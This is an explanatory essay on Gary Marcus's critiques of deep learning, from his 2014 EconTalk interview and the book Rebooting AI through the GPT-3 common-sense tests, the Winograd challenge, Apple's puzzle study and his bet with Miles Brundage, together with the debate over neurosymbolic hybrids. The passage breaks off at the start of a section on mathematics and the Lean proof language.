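# Gary Marcus on EconTalk and in Rebooting AI

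## What did Gary Marcus say on EconTalk, and what is Rebooting AI?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of how companies build artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate at MIT and taught psychology at New York University, according to the Mindscape podcast page *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning firm that Uber bought in 2016, and the robotics firm Robust.AI. In 2019 he published *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* with Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who has spent much of his career working on how to give machines everyday knowledge. EconTalk is a weekly interview podcast that has run since 2006. Its host, the economist Russ Roberts, works at Shalem College in Jerusalem and Stanford's Hoover Institution, and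 its guests include doctors, philosophers and historians as well as economists.

Marcus objects to the dominance of deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from many adjustable numbers tuned on examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build one that spots cats, engineers run labeled photographs through it, measure how far each answer is from the label, and adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the answers are usually right. Large language models, like the one ChatGPT runs on, are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

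Symbolic AI, the older approach, applies explicit rules and search to structured statements, as ordinary computer programs do. For example, given that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Cara's father, plus a rule defining grandmothers, a symbolic program will conclude that Ann is Cara's grandmother. The same rule works for any three names, and the program needs no training examples. But people have to write the rules, and they haven't yet written enough to cover ordinary life.

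Marcus's EconTalk interview with Roberts dates from 15 December 2014, two weeks after Roberts interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom about *Superintelligence*. Marcus did not discuss *Rebooting AI* with Roberts in 2019. EconTalk's listings include 52 episodes from that year, numbers 664 to 715, and Marcus is not a guest on any of them. He discussed the book on other podcasts, including TWIML AI's *Rebooting AI* in September 2019 and The Jim Rutt Show's *Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* (episode 25), released on 14 November 2019.

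### The 2014 interview

The EconTalk conversation, "Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain", runs 58 minutes. According to Roberts's summary in *EconTalk Archives, 2014*, Marcus's main claim was that truly transformative smart machines were still a long way away, because the exponential improvements so far had come in hardware and not in software. A faster chip runs the same program more quickly but, on this view, does not make it any better at understanding its input.

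Marcus made the point more sharply a few weeks later on Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question each year. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015), he wrote that narrow applications such as chess and route-finding had advanced exponentially, while five decades of work on general intelligence had brought "scarcely more than linear progress". He thought phone assistants were only modestly better than ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords.

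Roberts was more optimistic than Marcus. In an exchange that the blog Afflictor printed that week, he listed Google Translate, Siri and the navigation app Waze as real progress, but agreed with Marcus that such systems were only "narrowly smart". For example, the translation engines of the time quickly produced mediocre translations by drawing on human translators' earlier work, but could not answer a basic question about the passage they had just translated.

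The two also discussed big data, the practice of collecting enormous data sets and searching them for patterns. Marcus complained that it relied too heavily on correlations, which don't show why two things go together. He and Davis had given an example in a *New York Times* essay that April: from 2006 to 2011, the American murder rate and the market share of the browser Internet Explorer fell together. A program given only this correlation would have no basis for doubting that one caused the other. Marcus (2014) granted in *Big Data* that almost every field would benefit from large, carefully collected data sets, but he objected to treating them as magic.

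Roberts then asked whether critics of AI were just moving the goalposts. Skeptics say that a computer will never do some particular thing, and when a computer does it, they reply that the problem was easy and name another. Marcus accepted part of this. He knew the old saying that people call something AI until a machine can do it, and engineering afterwards. But he did not think the goalposts had shifted as much as Roberts supposed. He had no objection in principle to a thinking machine, and he was not convinced by the philosophers who had argued that one could never exist. He said that machines would eventually have the flexibility of human intelligence.

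### How the forecasts turned out

Marcus was willing to predict when that might happen. He was responding both to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected true artificial intelligence in about 15 years, and to the sudden public alarm about superintelligent machines. HAL, in the table below, is the talking computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

| Marcus's forecast, December 2014 | Falls due | Result |
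|---|---|---|
| "Nothing too exciting" in the next decade | December 2024 | Wrong |
| No machine like HAL in ten years | December 2024 | Right, with a qualification |
| No true AI on Kurzweil's schedule of about 15 years | About 2029 | Open |
| Human-level AI is a matter of decades or centuries | No fixed date | Open |

The first forecast failed badly. Within the decade, a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players (2016), another predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to earn its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and ChatGPT brought large language models to hundreds of millions of people. In December 2024 itself, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 88% at its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorized answers. Marcus did say there would be progress, and "too exciting" could charitably be read as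 "on the scale of HAL". The forecast would then hold, but it would be the same as the next one.

Marcus was right about HAL, though more so about some of its abilities than others. By December 2024 ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation and comment on live video from a phone's camera, which covers a good deal of what HAL does on screen, but nobody could have trusted it to run a ship, as HAL does. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It completed about 15% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, or 22% when allowed more steps, compared with about 72% for people.

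Marcus added that people in the field would agree with him and that nobody expected a HAL within ten years, which was roughly true, though "nobody" was too strong. When Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022 and a 50% chance by sometime in the 2040s. Marcus's range of "decades or centuries" extended much later.

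Marcus's longest-range forecast is hard to test, because almost any arrival date for human-level AI after the mid-2030s would fit it. An earlier arrival would count against him. He has since narrowed the range and no longer suggests it could take centuries. After his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he said on the podcast Keen On America that artificial general intelligence, a system with the breadth of human intelligence, would not come in 2027 or perhaps even by 2050, but would come by 2100. As of December 2026, the date Kurzweil predicted, which Marcus rejected, is about three years away. People will argue over whether Marcus was right, because he and Roberts never settled what would count as "true" AI.

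The Edge essay is easier to score because Marcus named things that no machine could yet do. One was to write an essay that would pass a freshman composition class, which any leading chatbot could do by December 2024. Another was to pass an eighth-grade science exam. In September 2019, the month *Rebooting AI* came out, the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo program correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York State's exam. Marcus also wanted a machine that could read everything on the Web about war and plot a decent campaign, but there is no agreed test for that.

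Marcus considered three possible sources of progress, which were bigger and faster machines, better learning algorithms with more data, and an understanding of what evolution had built into the human brain. He expected the most from the third. The exciting advances of the next decade came mostly from the other two, as engineers trained much larger neural networks on much more data with much more computing power. The gap he had described between hardware and software was real in 2014, but it closed faster than he expected because deep learning could turn extra hardware into better software.

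### Why he worried anyway

Roberts asked why people were suddenly so frightened of smart machines if they were so far off. Marcus couldn't fully explain the change, but guessed that it came from Bostrom's book and from hype that made AI look closer than it was. He thought the worry was justified, though. He had wanted to write about it for *The New Yorker* a couple of years earlier, but his editor had warned him that it would sound like science fiction and hurt his reputation as a sober scientist.

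Marcus argued that the harm a faulty program can do depends on how much it controls. A coding error in a phone game crashes the phone, but a faulty program connected to the stock market can lose a fortune in minutes, as had already happened to one company. (He did not name it, but the description fits Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012.) If software controls trains, an error can kill people. Marcus expected machines to be given more and more control. He said that nobody knew how to keep the more autonomous ones in check and that there was not even a theory of how to regulate them. Anybody could build any program they liked, a situation he compared to the Wild West.

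Marcus's argument has held up better than his forecasts because it doesn't depend on them. The danger he described requires only a faulty program with too much power. Bostrom had told Roberts's listeners that machines far more intelligent than people would threaten human existence unless someone acted early. Marcus assumed that such machines would come one day, but he doubted that human extinction would follow as surely as the physicist Stephen Hawking seemed to think. Computers had grown steadily more capable without showing any interest in people's property or health.

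Marcus proposed to Roberts that programming standards be raised to reduce mistakes that would be catastrophic in an advanced system. This remedy has held up less well. It suits a case like Knight Capital's, where the fault was in code that people had written and could have checked line by line, but it suits neural networks much less, because their behavior comes from training and there is no faulty line to find.

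### The book

*Rebooting AI* makes the case more fully. Marcus and Davis argue that deep learning captures the statistics of its training data without building a world model, an internal representation of a situation that is updated as new information arrives. They say this makes systems brittle, meaning that they fail when conditions differ slightly from those they were trained on. The book begins with the "AI chasm" between ambition and reality, which Marcus and Davis divide into three gaps: a gullibility gap (people see a mind behind small signs of intelligence), an illusory progress gap (people mistake success on an easy piece of a problem for success on the whole) and a robustness gap (a system works some of the time but not dependably). The next chapters cover what is at stake, how deep learning works and where it breaks, why computers cannot really read, and why there are no real household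 robots. Later chapters cover what the study of the human mind can teach engineers, common sense (the everyday knowledge of objects, people, space, time and cause that speakers leave unsaid), and trust. Marcus and Davis propose joining neural networks with symbolic methods and building in some knowledge from the start.

Much of this overlapped with the 2014 interview. Marcus discussed Google Translate again with Rutt, a businessman turned podcast host. By then the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was citing it as proof that neural networks understand. Marcus replied, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, that it could translate a scene from Harry Potter without understanding what had happened in it. He and Rutt also discussed AlphaGo, the program behind the 2016 Go victory. It had trained on the standard 19-by-19 board, and Marcus said it would need another 30 million games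 to learn to play on an 18-by-18 board. That was a fair criticism of AlphaGo but not of neural networks in general, since KataGo, a Go program released the same year as the Rutt interview, handles many board sizes with a single network.

The case for built-in knowledge goes back to the bet on evolution in the Edge essay. Marcus told Rutt that a baby born with no expectation that objects persist would need a very long time to work out from raw sensation that objects exist. He drew support from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems. The theorem gives him less support than it seems to, because it averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, and a method can do poorly on those while doing well on nearly everything people care about. The baby example is the better argument, but it shows only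 that built-in knowledge saves time, and engineers can sometimes make up for lost time with more data.

The nearest thing to a *Rebooting AI* episode on EconTalk is *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence*, released on 6 January 2020. Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, discussed her own book, *Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that much of what people call learning in machines is unlike human learning, and that machines could do only narrow, explicit tasks and transferred little of that ability to similar ones. This is very close to what Marcus and Davis mean by brittleness.

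## Did neural networks fail for lack of common sense?

In 2019, Marcus and Davis argued that neural networks learn statistics and build no world model. Without one, they said, a network cannot infer what a text leaves unstated. They concluded that networks do well on material that resembles their training data but fail when conditions change.

Understanding text takes common sense because writers leave so much out. Marcus said on The Jim Rutt Show that nobody bothers to write that a dropped object hits the ground, since every reader knows it. In *Gary Marcus*, a 2019 episode of the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that machines did not know that bottles contain water or that people drink it to quench their thirst. A reader without those facts could not follow a story in which someone takes a risk because the water is running out.

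Marcus and Davis also had to explain why so many people thought machines could already read. Part of their answer was the gullibility gap. Marcus's example was ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by matching keywords. If a user mentioned trouble with a girlfriend, ELIZA might ask about the user's family, and some people took it for a real psychiatrist.

The rest of the answer was the illusory progress gap. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests one easy part of reading, which is marking the words in a passage that answer a question. In January 2018 programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher than humans, and headline writers announced that machines could read better than people. Marcus replied that a nine-year-old can also infer things the passage never states. That was a fair criticism of the headlines, because SQuAD did not test that kind of inference.

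### The evidence in 2019

One of Marcus's favorite examples came from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained a neural network on the standard game with A3C, a leading trial-and-error learning method of the time. They then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. The network averaged 0.60 points a game, or 11.10 when the researchers gave it the shapes of objects and the position of each part of the paddle. Their own program, which learned rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged 41.42. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the plain network averaged 9.55 and their program averaged 35.22.

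The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues worked at Vicarious, the company that built the winning program. They gave no A3C score for ordinary Breakout, so their results don't show how far its score fell. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, while DeepMind had used 50 million for its 2015 Atari player. Still, a person who had learned the game would hardly notice the change. Engineers can fix this problem by varying the paddle's height during training, but that only helps with changes they have thought of.

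AlphaGo's dependence on a 19-by-19 board was the same kind of failure. Marcus added that the program had no concept of a board with stones on it. It could not have recognized the stones under different lighting or picked one up.

His language example was GPT-2, the text-predicting network that OpenAI released in 2019. He gave it the start of a sentence in which a water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, and had it fill in roughly how much was left. One completion was 200 gallons, and another was six to eight drops of beer.

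A reader gets this right without noticeable effort. The bottle held some water, probably a liter or less, and breaking it let the water out. "All" means that the whole amount left, so the bottle now holds almost none and the water is on the floor. To work this out, a program would have to represent the bottle and the water as separate things, along with the bottle's capacity, the water's location and the effect of breakage on a container. It would then have to change the water's location while keeping the total amount the same, which would rule out beer appearing, because there was none to begin with.

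GPT-2 gave every possible next word a probability, picked one, and repeated. After "leaving roughly", a number and a unit are likely, and no step in this procedure checks the number against the size of a bottle. The procedure still allows the network to contain a model of the bottle, and a network that predicts such sentences well enough might have to develop one, because keeping track of where the water went helps predict the next word. The prompt is also a little unfair, since hardly anyone writes "leaving roughly zero".

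Marcus said that the systems of 2019 lacked common sense, that making them bigger would not supply it, and that passing a test of common sense does not show that a system has any. He was right about the systems of 2019, as GPT-2 failed on prompts about bottles, cookies and lost keys. His claims about size and tests have had a more complicated history.

### Did bigger networks fix it?

In mid-2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers as GPT-2. Marcus and Davis tested it that August and published the results in *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer had stained suit pants and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court. Asked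 where clothes left at the dry cleaner's were, it replied that it had a lot of clothes. Marcus and Davis concluded that a hundred times more data had "helped, but only a bit".

They anticipated the objection that a better prompt would have produced a better answer. In the juice case it did, when they rewrote the question as a multiple-choice item about dangerous mixtures. They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to trust a system, but a weaker reason to think that it has no relevant knowledge, since GPT-3's information that the mixture was safe had to come from somewhere.

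The article printed failures, but the full results were more mixed. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, posted all 157 tests, which covered about 80 examples. By their own count, GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed on 70 and gave flawed answers on 16.

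In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the published prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) scored it at 4.5 out of 6, and at between five and seven out of nine on an earlier set that GPT-2 had failed. He described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple things it can't do, and a bigger model does them a year or two later. The newer model still failed the water bottle prompt. Assuming a one-liter bottle, it said that about two-thirds of the water had been lost and a third of a liter was left. Its only mistake was to miss the meaning of "all". The answer was much closer than 200 gallons, because the amounts fit inside a bottle and add up to a full one.

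Marcus and Davis then found a real flaw in Alexander's method. He had tested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 examples through the newer version:

| Version of GPT-3 | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
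| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The newer version got worse at some things. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit there, two leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five. With samples this small, a change of five points could easily be chance. The grading was also strict. When a prompt described a diner with a bowl of soup and no spoon, GPT-3 suggested using a straw or asking the waiter for a spoon, and Davis and Marcus marked that as a failure. But they acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer.

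In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that any given question was now more likely to get a correct answer, but saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the newer models had more data about how people string words together but still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures.

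Alexander makes his better argument in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about a billion adjustable numbers and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He suggested 100 trillion for the human brain, but called this the irresponsible answer because nobody knows how to make the comparison. By those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander could not see how that showed a larger network would fail. He thought a world model might simply be what pattern-matching becomes when the patterns are deep enough. He also put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, so wrong answers to them don't show that a part of the mind is missing.

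In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had misrepresented him as saying GPT's failures "prove" that statistical AI is a dead end. He had a point, since his 2020 essay on GPT-2 said only that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. But he was often less careful. On Mindscape in early 2022, he said the field had not really made progress at all on language understanding and reasoning, which was already hard to reconcile with the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

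GPT-4 came out in March 2023. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had put the famous prompts into the training data, and another replied that a couple of reworded versions worked just as well. A couple of rewordings is a small test, but people have since asked chatbots an enormous number of everyday questions that no one had prepared for, and answers as bad as the grape juice death are now rare enough to make the news.

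So Marcus was mostly wrong to think that this approach could make little more progress on common sense. He can still argue that the progress did not come from size alone. GPT-4 also learned from people's ratings of its answers, and the "reasoning models" that followed from late 2024 learned by trial and error to write out intermediate steps before answering. In February 2025, according to the headline on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, he declared that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". That claim is much narrower than his claim about GPT-3, because it concerns human-level intelligence and one way of reaching it.

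### Does passing a test show understanding?

The best example supporting Marcus's caution about tests is one that he and Davis helped to write up. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because only one word changes, a shortcut such as "choose the nearest noun" will get one sentence right and the other wrong. Levesque thought that a program would need to know something about objects and containers to do much better than chance.

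For years the programs did little better. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. In May 2019 a neural network reached 72.5% on the standard set, and in November another reached 90.1%, two months after *Rebooting AI* came out. Davis and Marcus later wrote about the result with three other researchers, including a developer of the May system. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) called the outcome sobering and said it had been a mistake to assume that a machine must use common sense for this task because people do. A network trained on half a trillion words could pick up enough patterns to work out whether a pronoun referred to the trophy or the suitcase, without being able to use the same facts to pack a box.

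The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in a 2011 email, predicting that clever tricks would beat the challenge without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues agreed that he had been right. They also cited Yanai Elazar and others, who found that scores dropped significantly after they tightened the grading and corrected for clues in the data and the training.

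Marcus and Davis could consistently treat failures as evidence while discounting successes. Anyone who understands bottles will get the bottle question right, so a wrong answer is strong evidence against understanding, while a right answer could come from understanding or from a shortcut. The danger is that no result could ever prove a critic who reasons this way wrong. Kocijan and colleagues partly addressed this by suggesting that a better test might involve reading a long document and answering open questions in free form, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now do both every day. They make mistakes, sometimes bad ones, but it is hard to see how they could do as well as they do with word patterns that are useful for nothing else.

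Marcus and Alexander had a version of this argument again in July 2025. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT had drawn five complicated scenes correctly, which won him a bet with a reader. Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that he had won, but pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years. Marcus's own request for five odd characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear, failed four times in a row. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that the model also managed new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus said that counterexamples would be much harder to find once real general intelligence arrived, and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This was the most useful part of the exchange, because people can measure how long a skeptic has to search for a failure.

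In the same reply Marcus cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The best published scores were then below 20%, but in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%. Those puzzles don't involve everyday objects such as bottles or suitcases. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday physical and social situations, is closer to what Marcus meant by common sense. The best model scored about 42% on it in late 2024 and about 76% in November 2025, compared with about 84% for a small group of people.

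### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people read as a vindication of Marcus. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

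Models without the extra reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning helped on harder ones. Past a certain level of difficulty, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and the models wrote less reasoning as they approached that level, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution procedure did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that needed 11.

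Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a reply within days. He pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. He also objected that the models had to list every move of the tower puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves with 15 disks. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves, the models wrote it correctly. Marcus thought this missed the point, because a system that can state a procedure should be able to follow it, but he admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

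A Spanish team then reran the tests. When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved cases with more than a hundred pairs of travelers, so that part of Apple's result was an error. But they still had trouble at around eight disks on the tower puzzle, even when the researchers let them work in stages.

The tower result is weak evidence about common sense, since the puzzle's rules are all on the page. It is better evidence about whether a model can keep an accurate record of a changing situation, which is the other half of the 2019 argument. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, got language models through the more than one million moves of the 20-disk puzzle without an error. They solved the engineering problem by splitting the job into single moves, having several copies of the model vote on each one, and using an ordinary program instead of the network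 to keep track of the disks.

### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for a world model directly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence against the claim that networks trained only to predict sequences learn nothing but statistics.

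But such models can be patchy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi directions in Manhattan until its routes were almost always valid. The street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist. When they closed 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The Breakout network had failed in a similar way seven years earlier, when researchers moved the paddle. The two studies suggest that Marcus and Davis were wrong to say that networks don't build world models, but right that a network can do very well on familiar material with a bad world model.

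### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has put money on a much broader test. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity that the winner picks, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. At those odds Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

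One might expect an ordinary adult to manage four of the tasks, which are following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing a newspaper-quality obituary and picking up an unfamiliar video game within hours. Two require an expert, namely writing persuasive legal briefs and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The film and novel tasks are close to the reading test that Kocijan and colleagues had recommended. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in a strange kitchen.

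An early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83% chance. As of December 2026 the bet is open, with just over a year to run, and a panel of judges will decide it. AI's progress in mathematics since 2024 has put the proof task within reach. Brundage could also argue that this progress satisfies the discovery task, if the judges will accept a theorem as a scientific discovery. Five of the other tasks require the system to make nothing up or to get things reliably right, so ability alone won't win them. Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks, so even if AI manages everything else, he still needs a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery.

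## Did progress need a hybrid of neural networks and symbols?

Marcus and Davis wanted to keep deep learning as part of hybrid systems, in which neural networks would recognize patterns and symbolic parts would do the reasoning. The symbolic parts would supply explicit rules with variables, compositionality, some knowledge built in from the start, and a large store of common sense.

A variable is a placeholder that any value can fill. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) gives the equation y = 3x + 2. A program that contains this rule returns 11 when x is 3, and it is just as accurate for values of x it has never been given. A network that learns the relation from examples is not guaranteed to be accurate for new values. In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus discussed a network with two billion adjustable numbers. After training on 50 million arithmetic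 records, it still got many long multiplications wrong, while a pocket calculator gets them all right.

Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and how they are joined. Marcus explained it on The Jim Rutt Show with a nested sentence about his new iPhone, which with names added becomes "Ann thinks that Bob knows that Gary likes his iPhone." "Gary likes his iPhone" is true or false by itself. "Bob knows that Gary likes his iPhone" can be true only if Gary does like it, because nobody can know a falsehood. Adding "Ann thinks that" removes this guarantee, since Ann may be wrong about both Bob and the phone. Swapping the outer layers gives "Bob knows that Ann thinks that Gary likes his iPhone", which uses the same words but guarantees that Ann has that opinion. A program that builds the meaning one layer at a time gets both sentences right, and could also handle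 six layers. Marcus complained that the networks of 2019 mostly matched sentences to others with similar vocabulary. Today's chatbots handle sentences like these easily, although nobody programmed the layers into them.

Marcus's example of built-in knowledge was a newborn ibex, which can climb down a mountainside a few hours after birth. He argued that it could not have learned three-dimensional geometry in 180 minutes, so it must be born with some. That seems right, but the ibex got its knowledge from evolution, a very long process of trial and error with no programmer. Training on a large part of the internet also gives a language model a lot of information before its first conversation. The ibex is a good argument against starting from nothing, but it doesn't show that engineers should write the starting knowledge by hand.

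### Cyc

The computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write out everyday knowledge by hand in formal logic. It now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). For example, given that daughters are children, that parents love their children and that people smile when they see a person they love, Cyc can conclude that a mother will smile when her daughter walks in.

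Most people in AI regard Cyc as a failure. After decades of work it had few commercial uses, people had to enter much of the knowledge themselves, and it had little ability to take in ordinary English. Marcus told Rutt that this verdict might be too quick. He thought Lenat might have solved one part of the problem, drawing inferences from knowledge already in the system, and that people wrongly dismissed this part because Cyc hadn't succeeded commercially. Lenat had shown him Cyc working out why characters in *Romeo and Juliet* acted as they did, and Marcus found it more sophisticated than anything else available. But he admitted that much of the knowledge about the play was written by hand. He would have added probabilities to Cyc's strict logic, and he guessed that a new attempt would cost $500 million.

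Probabilities would help with an objection from the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who told Scientific American that turning common sense into math was "almost surely a bad idea". Everyday rules have too many exceptions. Some parents, for example, do not love their children. The work of entering the knowledge was a bigger problem. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat reported an attempt to have GPT-3 translate English into Cyc's language. The output looked right at first, but in one statement the thing touching a blue object was a date. By then language models were picking up a rough, uneven version of common sense from text, without anyone coding it. Of everything Marcus and Davis asked for, the coded store of common sense has fared worst, and no leading chatbot relies on one for its common sense.

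### Two hybrids from the time of the book

Hybrids with less ambitious symbolic parts were already doing well in 2019. Marcus's best example was AlphaGo. One of its networks gives each legal move a probability, based on what strong players chose in about 30 million recorded positions. Another estimates the chance of winning from a given position. An ordinary program runs a tree search, keeping a branching record of moves and replies. It repeatedly follows a path down the branches, favoring moves that have scored well and promising moves that it has hardly tried. When it reaches a new position, it gets an estimate of the chance of winning and uses that to update the score of every move on the path. After thousands of passes, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

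Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so search would be impractical without networks to narrow it. DeepMind measured how much search added in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without human games. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. The program therefore needed search, but the network alone was nearly as strong as the complete 2015 AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, which was rated 3,144. Learning had made up for most of the older program's search, although the new network had learned by imitating a search's choices.

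In OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019, a symbolic algorithm from the 1990s chose which face to turn, and a neural network trained in simulation moved the fingers. OpenAI described the system as a pair of neural networks, and Marcus objected that the old algorithm did the actual solving. He was right about that, but software had been solving the cube for decades. The new achievement was the handling, which was also where the system failed. The hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles.

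### The case against hybrids

In March 2019, six months before *Rebooting AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and that this helps for a while until a more general method with more computing power overtakes those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries, and leave out what people have already discovered about space or objects.

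Sutton's conclusion directly contradicts Marcus and Davis on built-in knowledge, but not on search. He named learning and search as two general methods that keep improving with more computing power, and Marcus counts search as symbolic. Both men can therefore cite AlphaGo as support. Their disagreement is about whether people should write a machine's knowledge by hand, and on this point AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from only the rules, supports Sutton. He still held his view in 2025, when he said that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American.

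Geoffrey Hinton objected to symbols themselves. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, he, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio pointed out that a symbol has no useful inner structure, so a program can tell only whether two symbols are the same or different. A network represents a word as a long list of numbers, and similar words get similar lists, so some of what it learns about dogs carries over to wolves. On this view, people use symbols to communicate but don't need to reason with them. According to Marcus's 2025 essay, Hinton told a G7 audience in 2018 that building a hybrid was like adding electricity to a gasoline engine when you could build an electric car. He also said that recent progress had not come "from people putting programs inside".

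Bengio was closer to Marcus. When the two debated in Montreal in December 2019, Bengio agreed that AI needed variables, compositionality and step-by-step reasoning. But he wanted networks to learn these abilities, helped by attention, which lets a network select which information to use at each step. He did not want to attach an old-fashioned rule system, because such systems learn poorly from large amounts of data, handle uncertainty badly and have no connection to perception. He also thought deep learning was not limited to the designs of 2019, so their failures did not refute it. This was reasonable, but it made his position hard to test, because almost any later success could count as deep learning.

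### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics should favor Marcus's position, since it consists of exact rules applied to variables. It also has an excellent symbolic tool in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. People have already written more than two million lines of mathematics in this form for Mathlib, the Lean community's library.

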